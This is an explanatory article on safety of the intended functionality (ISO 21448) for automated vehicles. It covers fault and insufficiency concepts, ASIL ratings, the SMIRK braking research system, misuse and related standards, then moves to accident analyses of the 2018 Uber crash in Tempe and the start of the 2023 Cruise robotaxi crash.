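# Safety of the intended function in autonomous systems, and why it is hard to validate

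## Function, fault and hazard in safety engineering

The safety of the intended function is the branch of safety engineering that deals with machines that cause harm even though every part works as designed, because what they were designed to do is dangerous in some situation. It matters most for autonomous systems, which sense their surroundings and act on them without a person directing each step. Road vehicles have their own international standard for it, ISO 21448, published in June 2022 (ISO, 2022). An older and larger standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which is protection against the more familiar danger that a part breaks or a program contains a mistake.

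An automatic emergency brake can illustrate most of the terms behind both standards. It monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule requiring these brakes on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for another vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving them two more years. Its administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

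Researchers have had few open systems of this kind to study, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built one, which they describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in an industry-grade driving simulator. Its only function is to brake, and its makers warn that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. They published the code, the training images and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) for its machine-learned part.

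### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and in ISO 21448 the term refers to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Sudden full braking in dense traffic is therefore a hazard, but a frayed cable is not. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standards aim for the absence of "unreasonable" risk, which ISO defines as risk judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate a risk, but they need a standard from outside engineering to decide whether it is unreasonable.

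Borg and his colleagues held a workshop to identify SMIRK's hazards and found two categories. The system might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, with a high risk of death, but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Both ratings assume that a human is in the driving seat, and the high controllability of a missed pedestrian also assumes that the driver is paying attention.

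Reducing either hazard increases the other. If engineers set the system to report a pedestrian on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer people but brake more often when no one is there. Borg and colleagues found that the formula they used to choose among candidate versions of the software contained a decision about this trade-off, so the whole team had to agree on it.

### Fault, error and failure

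*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard chain of fault, error and failure that engineers use to describe how a system goes wrong. A fault, such as a broken component or a design mistake, causes an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state. The error leads to a failure, in which the system departs from the behaviour that its makers specified or that people implicitly expect.

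Suppose a solder joint cracks in the radar of an emergency brake. The crack is the fault. The radar then reports that a pedestrian 40 metres away is 90 metres away, and the computer stores the wrong distance, which is the error. If the brake engages too late as a result, the system has failed. If the computer instead compares the reading with one from a tenth of a second earlier and discards it because the jump is implausible, the error does not become a failure. Engineers call this fault tolerance, as opposed to fault avoidance, which means preventing faults from occurring. When both fall short, designers try to make the failure safe. A train, for instance, can stop when a component fails. Cars can't be made safe as easily by stopping, since an unexpected stop is one of SMIRK's two hazards.

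The chain from fault to failure repeats at each level of a machine. The guidelines to ISO 26262, part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it. For example, a failure of the radar is a fault in the braking system. A failure of the larger system becomes a hazard only if it can contribute to an accident in the surroundings where it occurs.

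Bloomfield and Rushby define failure broadly, to include departures from behaviour that people "implicitly" expect. By their definition, a brake that stops for a traffic cone has failed even if it did exactly what its designers wrote down. ISO 26262 defines failure more narrowly, as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

### From requirements to a working system

Engineers describe what they are building at three levels. Requirements state the effects the system should have in the world, an idea that Bloomfield and Rushby credit to the software engineer Michael Jackson. The specification describes how the system should behave to produce those effects and how its parts divide the work. The implementation is the hardware and software.

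SMIRK has one top-level safety requirement: it must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians and the "only if" rules out ghost braking. Software cannot act on a word like "imminent", so the team turned it into a number. The radar estimates the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. When this falls below four seconds, the part of the software that recognises pedestrians has to meet several targets, among them these:

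- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It reports a false pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one of the five.

The team calls all of these "requirements", but in the three-level scheme they belong to the specification because they describe the behaviour of a part rather than an effect on the road. A recogniser can meet its specification while missing one pedestrian in twenty at close range, even though the top requirement allows no missed pedestrians.

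Two kinds of checking, verification and validation, follow from the three levels. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. For SMIRK, engineers run the recogniser on images not used in its training and compare the percentage of correct answers with 93%. Validation means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, are what real-world safety requires.

The four-second threshold shows the difference. The team took it from an earlier system and validated it by calculating braking distances for different speeds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a standing pedestrian reaches the threshold at 80 metres. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. On a dry road, where a car can slow by about 8 metres per second every second, that is 400/16, or 25 metres. On ice the deceleration may be only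 2, and the car needs 100 metres. Whether four seconds is enough therefore depends on the road, even if a verifier finds that the software implements the threshold perfectly.

In principle, verification can be perfectly accurate, because it compares one description with another or with a finished artefact. Validation depends on assumptions about the environment, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider often the hardest and most error-prone part of systems engineering. Experience in aviation supports their view. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, and that investigators have attributed all the failures to the validation of requirements or to the steps that feed into it. Bloomfield and Rushby are experienced practitioners, but they do not present the underlying accident data,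 and their claim concerns software that engineers understand in detail. They expect verification to be difficult for machine-learned systems, so the aviation record does not show that validation is the only problem for cars.

### Sensing, planning and acting

Engineers commonly divide an autonomous system's work into three stages: sensing its surroundings, planning a response, and acting through motors, brakes or steering. In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects in front of the car and a single forward-facing camera supplies images. The software calculates the time to collision for each object on a collision course. If that time is short enough, the recogniser examines the part of the camera image where the radar found the object. A separate check, called a safety cage, rejects images unlike anything in the training data. If the recogniser identifies a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the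 image, a braking module commands full braking power.

The recogniser is a machine-learned component based on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a type of neural network. The team trained the network on labelled images, adjusting its numerical weights to make its answers match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The trained network divides an image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts boxes that might contain an object, each with a class and a confidence score. The software then removes duplicate boxes.

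Bloomfield and Rushby explain that developers arrive at the behaviour of a component built this way by experiment over a large but limited set of examples, and that its internal operation is opaque to detailed understanding. An inspector can read the braking module's code and follow what happens when the time to collision drops to 3.9 seconds, but the recogniser has no line of code that defines a pedestrian. The recogniser's quality also depends on its examples. SMIRK's came from a simulator, and Borg and colleagues concluded that this particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, the images that teach the network what is not a pedestrian.

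The makers of a driving system specify its operational design domain, or ODD, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". The conditions can concern place, time or environment, and include properties of the vehicle, such as its speed and sensor range. SMIRK's designers deliberately chose a small domain, limited to rural roads, but the safety case for its one learned component was still large. In a real car, the domain also affects who is responsible. According to ISO, a driver who activates a system outside the domain stated in the user manual is misusing it, whether or not the car could have prevented the activation.

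### Functional safety under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011 and was revised in 2018. ISO adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard written with industrial plants in mind. A plant often has a protection system, such as a safety valve, that is separate from its ordinary controls. In a car that separation is not always possible, because safety depends on how the ordinary control systems behave.

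Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways in which a malfunction could endanger people and rate each combination of hazard and driving situation on three scales. Severity (S) runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure (E) runs from 0 to 4 and reflects how often the situation arises. Controllability (C) runs from 0 for events that people can generally control to 3 for events that they can barely control or cannot control at all. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). If no rating is zero, a sum S + E + C of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

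As an exercise, the table classifies SMIRK's two hazards. The classes are translated from the verbal ratings by Borg and colleagues, and exposure is assumed to be the highest for both hazards.

| Hazard | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Ghost braking | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

On these assumptions, unwanted braking gets a stricter level than failing to brake for a pedestrian, even though the brake exists to protect pedestrians. The levels differ only because of the driver's ability to step in. The classes rest on judgement, so two manufacturers may rate the same hazard differently.

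Engineers assign at least one safety goal to each hazardous event with an ASIL, then refine the goal into hardware and software requirements. ISO gives the airbag as an example. One hazard is that it inflates without a crash, so the safety goal is for it to inflate only in a crash that requires it. A design can meet this goal with two independent accelerometers, mounted in different orientations, and two independent firing circuits. The airbag inflates only if both circuits close, so a single defective sensor cannot set it off.

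Engineers usually guard against random hardware failures, which occur unpredictably as parts age or break, by duplicating a part and comparing the copies. They can estimate the rates of these failures, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) sets numerical targets for them. The standard's vocabulary describes a system with two temperature sensors that switches to a safe state when they disagree by 5 °C or more, and another that compares the outputs of two processors cycle by cycle. Comparison does not detect a fault that affects both copies in the same way, such as two sensors drifting together.

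Systematic faults come from the design or the specification, and all software faults are of this kind. Duplication does not protect against them, because every copy contains the same mistake. A second SMIRK recogniser with the same weights would make the same false detection on the same image, so comparing the two outputs would not reveal the error. Only a change to the design or the development process removes such a fault. ISO 26262 therefore prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing that become more demanding as the ASIL rises, and does not assign a failure probability to the software.

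All these measures protect a function that someone has already chosen. ISO 26262 does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. The first edition (ISO, 2011) made the same exclusion and included brake systems and adaptive cruise control among its examples. Suppose that SMIRK mistakes a traffic cone for a pedestrian and brakes hard, even though the radar measured correctly, the network computed its output correctly from its weights, and the brakes worked as commanded. One could still call the network's weakness a systematic fault, and ISO acknowledges this reading in ISO 21448. ISO nevertheless covers such weaknesses in that separate standard, with measures that complement the older ones, because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a vehicle deviate from it.

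## The intended function and how it can be unsafe without a fault

ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the "absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or its implementation". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO kept the definitions of risk and safety from ISO 26262. However, ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 addresses those caused by functional insufficiencies.

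ISO uses "intended function" to mean the function that the developer specified for the whole vehicle, which may differ from what the driver expects or what the developer should have wanted. A car that follows a dangerous specification is therefore still performing its intended function.

### Two kinds of functional insufficiency

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a distance from the vehicle in front. If the designers specified that distance incompletely, the car may follow too closely even though it meets the specification. Another example is a system that cannot process an uncommon road sign because the specification didn't include it.

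A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as slow computation or a sensor's short range. The limit can also be in the machinery that moves the car. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists the limited power of the steering system among the insufficiencies of a highway driving function.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates both kinds of insufficiency with an object detector. The specification is insufficient if engineers chose a detection range that is too short for the roads where the car will drive. If the range is right but the detector misses too many objects within it, the performance is insufficient. Either can leave the car heading for an obstacle without braking. Engineers can correct a badly chosen range by changing the requirement, but they need a better detector to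 fix a low detection rate.

Every sensor has limits, and most of them do no harm. ISO counts a limit as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established this, ISO calls the limit a "potential" insufficiency. A radar that reaches 60 metres may be adequate in a car park and insufficient on a motorway, so engineers need to know both the radar's limits and the situations it will be used in to find its insufficiencies.

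### From triggering condition to harm

ISO describes how an insufficiency leads to an injury as a chain of causes. One of its examples is an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle on a motorway. With some invented details, the chain runs as follows:

1. The car enters a bend where a large metal sign stands directly ahead of its sensors. This is the triggering condition.
2. The software cannot reliably tell such a sign from a vehicle, which is the functional insufficiency. It reports a vehicle, and ISO calls this wrong result an output insufficiency.
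3. The car brakes hard on a clear road. This is the hazardous behaviour.
4. The braking creates the potential for a collision from behind, which is the hazard.
5. Another car is following closely, so the braking can now injure someone. ISO calls this combination a hazardous event.
6. The driver behind cannot stop or swerve in time, and the cars collide. Harm occurs because nobody regained control.

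ISO treats the hazard, which comes from the braking car's behaviour, as the source of the harm. It treats the following car and the drivers' inability to react as contributing factors. On an empty road the same mistake would injure no one, but the insufficiency would remain.

A wrong output from one component does not always affect how the vehicle drives. For example, a false detection by SMIRK's recogniser makes the car brake only if the safety cage also accepts the image. ISO would call this a multiple-point insufficiency, because hazardous behaviour requires weaknesses in several components. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour.

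Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that ISO's model does not describe how errors develop over time. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle that its camera could first detect at 80 metres. On a dry road the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel another 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds, before it has to brake. The car can still stop if the detector misses the vehicle in a single image and braking starts slightly later, but it will hit the vehicle if the detector misses it for three seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose that engineers write requirements for patterns of errors, such as the total time a detector may miss an obstacle during an approach.

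On ice the same car might need 100 metres to stop, and even immediate detection would be too late. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's scheme, ice is one of the conditions that determine whether late braking leads to harm. It cannot be a triggering condition for a missed detection, because it does not alter the camera's image of the vehicle. The colour of the stopped vehicle may affect the detector but not the severity of a crash. Engineers judging how dangerous late braking is can therefore leave colour out of their model at first, and add it when they look for the causes of missed detections.

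ISO 21448 covers minor hazards as well as severe ones. Engineers have to look for causes whenever a hazard's severity and controllability are both above the lowest class, zero. A hazard that could cause only light injuries and that most drivers could easily control is rated S1 and C1, so it meets this condition. Under ISO 26262, however, its ratings add up to 6 even at the highest exposure, E4, which calls only for ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) goes further, stating that no functional-safety hazard corresponds to a SOTIF hazard in class 1 for either severity or controllability. That claim is too broad, because SMIRK's missed pedestrian is in class 1 for controllability and still reaches level B due to the severity of a collision.

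### What the standard leaves out

A car that brakes hard on an empty road may have a defective radar, an intruder in its software or a classifier that misread a sign. The passengers experience the same thing in each case, but engineers need different evidence and different remedies. ISO therefore divides the work by cause:

- Faults in electrical and electronic systems belong to ISO 26262.
- Attacks that exploit a weakness in the vehicle's security belong to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434.
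- Hazards of the technology itself, such as eye damage from the laser beam of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light), have their own specific standards. ISO 21448 also leaves out fire, electric shock and similar dangers, unless the intended function directly causes them.
- Deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use count as "feature abuse", which ISO 21448 does not cover.

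ISO also excludes established functions such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted design and testing methods. It does cover confusing displays, because a driver who misunderstands what the car is doing may fail to act.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, welcome ISO's step beyond component faults but consider its scope too narrow because it still covers mainly technical limits. They would add "systemic failures", which arise when components interact with one another and with their environment, and which can involve managers and regulators as well as machines. They also criticise ISO for giving no guidance on setting a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

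### Why foreseeable misuse is inside the scope

ISO defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. It includes mistakes and inattention, but not tampering or attempts to cause harm. ISO covers the misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, because a driver's conduct can start the events that lead to harm or remove the last chance to prevent it.

ISO treats direct misuse as a potential triggering condition because it can lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, if a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, the car may drive past a stop sign that the function was not designed to detect.

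Indirect misuse makes harm more likely or more severe without changing how the car behaves. One example is a passenger unbuckling a seat belt while the car drives itself. Another is a driver falling asleep while using a motorway assistant at level 2 on the scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary, so if the driver is asleep, nobody can correct a wrong course. Designers may add a camera that monitors the driver's attention, but the camera can also have insufficiencies. In ISO's example, harm then requires three things to coincide: the driver is inattentive, some condition prevents the camera from detecting this in time, and another condition makes the car steer wrongly.

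The function may be partly to blame even when the driver is asleep, because a design that depends on supervision uses the driver as a safeguard, and other parts of the design affect how well that safeguard works. ISO notes that overconfidence in the system can lead to misuse, and that a driver may believe a function is active when it is off. A manufacturer can influence both the overconfidence and the mistaken belief.

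Misuse is also hard to separate from ordinary operation. Birch, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)*, describe four states for a car with a function that drives in motorway traffic jams. The states depend on whether the function is on and whether the car is inside the function's operational design domain. In one of them, the function is driving in conditions it was not designed for. A driver can cause this by switching the function on too early, which is misuse, but a sudden loss of visibility can also cause it without any human error.

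Switching the function off at that moment may be unsafe too, because the driver may not be ready. Birch and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to argue that the car prevents early activation and detects when it leaves the domain. The car must then hand control to an alert driver or bring itself to a state of minimal risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* concludes more generally that safety within a domain is not enough for an autonomous vehicle, because it also has to be kept there, and by default the vehicle must do that itself.

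### Six cases

The following invented cases apply these distinctions. The last two are borderline.

| Case | Classification |
|---|---|
| Corrosion in a connector cuts off the camera's signal, and the car misses a pedestrian. | Component fault (ISO 26262) |
| Low sun dazzles a working camera, and the car misses a pedestrian. | Performance insufficiency; the sun is the triggering condition |
| An intruder changes the speed limits in the car's online map. | Cyberattack (ISO/SAE 21434) |
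| A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the attention check, then reads a book. | Deliberate abuse, outside ISO 21448 |
| Mud covers a camera lens, and the car continues at full speed. | Usually a functional insufficiency, but it depends on the design |
| A pedestrian detector never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs. | Insufficiency of either kind, or a systematic fault |

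A camera with mud on its lens isn't broken, and mud is an ordinary part of driving. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) classifies the ways cameras, lidar and radar go wrong. It assigns environmental interference to SOTIF, and hardware, calibration and software problems to ISO 26262. By that rule, the muddy lens falls under SOTIF.

The rule does not settle every version of the case, though. If the car has a lens washer and its pump has failed, there is a component fault. If nobody required the car to detect a blocked lens, the specification is insufficient. If a crack in the housing lets in moisture that fogs the lens on cold mornings, it takes both a fault and a weather condition to obscure the camera's view. Possenti and colleagues classify combined causes separately, as "synergistic" faults, and observe that these often involve an interaction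 between the subjects of the two standards.

How to classify the wheelchair case depends on the requirement and what the team did to meet it. If the requirement defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the specification is insufficient. If the team collected many images of wheelchair users and the network still recognises them poorly, the performance is insufficient. If the requirement named wheelchair users but the team collected no images of them, the developers departed from their own specification, which an engineer could reasonably call a systematic fault. If the requirement was only to detect a "pedestrian", the classification is unclear, because the training images then determine what the word means in practice.

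### Whether an insufficiency is a systematic fault

Engineers from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch discussed this difficulty before ISO 21448 existed. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues observe that a set of examples is only a partial specification. Software that handles every example correctly is basically correct from the viewpoint of software design, but it can still contain a systematic error with respect to the safety goal, because the developers chose an unsuitable model of the world or had too few examples.

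Their main example, an airbag, predates machine learning in cars. Its designers had treated a certain acceleration as the sign of an accident. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag inflated as the software specified, and an accident followed. The case led to a judgment of Germany's Federal Court in June 2009. Spanfelner and colleagues argued that if ISO 26262 excluded insufficiencies, it would also have to exclude airbags and stability control to be consistent, and would become "largely useless". They wanted the standard's second edition to cover functional insufficiencies.

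The definitions partly support this view, because ISO 26262 counts design and specification mistakes as systematic faults. ISO accepts that the definitions can be read this way but says engineers need specific measures against insufficiencies.

That reply is about the work engineers have to do, and it is convincing for performance insufficiencies. A programmer who finds a wrong sign in a formula can compare the code with the specification, correct it and show that the mistake has gone. Comparing a recogniser's code with its specification does not reveal its weakness. As Spanfelner and colleagues point out, testing every neuron in an untrained network shows only that each one works as a neuron should. Improving the recogniser does not remove the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms, so someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

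ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Under ISO 21448, engineers set an acceptance criterion for hazardous behaviour, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, which they can derive from traffic statistics. If the system does not meet the criterion, they can improve the system, restrict its use or arrange for a driver to take over. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) notes that the SOTIF process, unlike ISO 26262, explicitly includes repeated revision of the specification itself. Spanfelner and colleagues had also proposed statistical tests against an accepted rate of violations, so they and ISO agree on much of the method and differ mainly over which standard should contain it.

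ISO's reply that it has specific measures is least persuasive for insufficiencies of specification, the kind that most resembles an ordinary fault. A forgotten requirement is a classic systematic fault, and ISO 26262 already calls for engineers to validate that their safety goals are sufficient. *Risk Management Core* (2023) objects that ISO 21448 gives guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification. The standard lists general hazard analysis methods in its bibliography, so the objection is fair only if it means a dedicated method.

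Researchers also disagree about how sharp the boundary is. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider component insufficiencies a subject of both standards, though they add that ISO 26262 does not yet cover AI components well enough. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) separates insufficiencies from systematic failures, on the practical grounds that engineers deal with insufficiencies less systematically at design time, so the vehicle has to handle them while driving.

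The objection is therefore right that an insufficiency can be a systematic fault in the broad sense, and the two standards do not cover naturally distinct kinds of cause. For example, an airbag inflating when a car hits a pothole fits the definition of a functional insufficiency, yet ISO leaves airbags out of ISO 21448 because engineers already have trusted methods for them. A separate standard is still justified, since checking a product against its specification cannot reveal that the specification is dangerous or that a correctly built detector is not good enough. However, in borderline cases such as the wheelchair detector, each of two teams may assume that the other is responsible.

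### From the 2019 specification to the current revision

Spanfelner and colleagues had hoped that ISO would widen ISO 26262, but ISO's working group on functional safety, WG 8, took up the subject separately. According to *Development of the ISO 21448* (Schnellbach and Griessnig, 2019), it did so because assisted and automated driving posed new risks that no international standard explicitly covered as a whole.

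The first result was ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a 54-page "publicly available specification" published that January. It was mainly for emergency systems and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. ISO allowed engineers to consider it for higher levels, but warned that those levels might need additional measures. Its definition of SOTIF included foreseeable misuse as a source of hazards, alongside functional insufficiencies.

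The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, followed in June 2022. It has 181 pages and covers automation levels 1 to 5. ISO reworked the definitions to clarify the causal model and added a chapter on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the function. It removed misuse from the one-sentence definition but kept it in the scope and added it to the causal chain. It also replaced "triggering events" with "triggering conditions", which fits better because ISO defines an event as something that happens at a point in time, and several conditions can build up gradually before a car behaves dangerously.

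A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is in preparation. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start date. The project reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry. The entry still shows the 2022 scope, so it doesn't indicate what will change. The working group preparing the new edition is also responsible for ISO 26262, and Moritz Schneider of BMW has headed it since late 2025. When Hengl interviewed him for *Safety as a commitment to people* about the greatest challenges of autonomous driving, Schneider named the complexity of the systems and their interaction with the environment.

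### Machinery, aviation and robotics

Makers of earth-moving machines are also adopting the idea. An ISO committee is reviewing a draft standard, ISO 6135, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*. Its scope closely follows that of ISO 21448, including foreseeable misuse and excluding component faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, but it adds some provisions. The standard will not apply to machines that continue to learn after development, to cameras and other visibility aids that do not affect a machine's motion, or to machines built before its publication. It will apply to existing systems when someone adapts them for a new operational design domain, which makes sense if an insufficiency depends on the situations a machine meets.

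An earlier, related standard for factories, IEC 61496-4-2, covers protective devices that use cameras to recognise people near production machinery. Spanfelner and colleagues found it useful as a model for standard tests, but thought that car makers could not apply it directly.

Aviation addresses the problem through the development process. Traditional certification of aircraft software relies on development from requirements. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) considers this unsuitable for AI, which is developed from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore developing guidelines for "learning assurance", a counterpart to the assurance process for conventional software. Learning assurance overlaps only partly with SOTIF, which also covers insufficient specifications in rules that programmers write by hand. Both are concerned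 with operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how to specify one operating domain for the whole system and another for its learned part, using collision avoidance as the test case.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for several industries, with examples that include factory robots, ships and cars. It treats hazards as dependent on the setting, so a humanoid robot in a retirement home may pose different dangers from a physically identical one in a factory. The method includes one analysis of how errors could enter the machine's model of its surroundings, and another of decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect. The second analysis would apply to a car that detects a cyclist correctly but overtakes too closely. Unlike the two road-vehicle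 standards, the method covers normal behaviour and component failures in one safety case.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies ISO's vocabulary to robot navigation. Its AI agents turn triggering conditions, such as clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects, into layouts for a simulated space. If the navigation system violates its safety boundaries in a layout, the software records that layout as unsafe. The agents can also work from rules in everyday language, such as staying away from tables.

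## Accidents in which no component failed

Investigators and regulators have documented several accidents and near misses in which an automated car endangered people although none of its parts had broken. The cases below are all American. Few are pure examples, because inattentive people, poor management and ordinary mistakes usually also contributed. The official documents mostly do not use ISO 21448's vocabulary, so sorting their findings into insufficiencies and triggering conditions requires interpretation.

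### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

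| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
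| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where it would go, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time the label changed, it therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In ISO's terms, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, while discarding the history and not accounting for such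 pedestrians were insufficiencies of specification. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

Uber had also limited the car's braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up only gradually. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the collision still could not be avoided within the limits after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber said it added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms, the same concern that SMIRK's makers had about ghost braking.

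By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car could still have stopped in time 2.6 seconds before impact. It was about 50 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained. The car would have covered more than that before its braking reached the permitted maximum, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

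The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, but Uber's system switched the brake off whenever the system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

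The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one, rarely checked the videos of them at work, and had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

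Burton, McDermid and colleagues argue in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (2021) that failures of management and regulation contributed to both the technical insufficiencies and the operator's behaviour. The NTSB's evidence supports this. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks and trained its operators to watch for them, but its software did not allow for them. Operators told investigators that they met such people routinely, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

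Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible pedestrian goal. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's automatic braking active. It also put a second operator back in the car and limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision.

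### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's impact with the woman.

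- **7.9 seconds before:** She steps into a crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crosses its lane, because its software predicts that she will be gone when it arrives.
- **2.9 seconds before:** A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering.
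- **Impact:** The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her.
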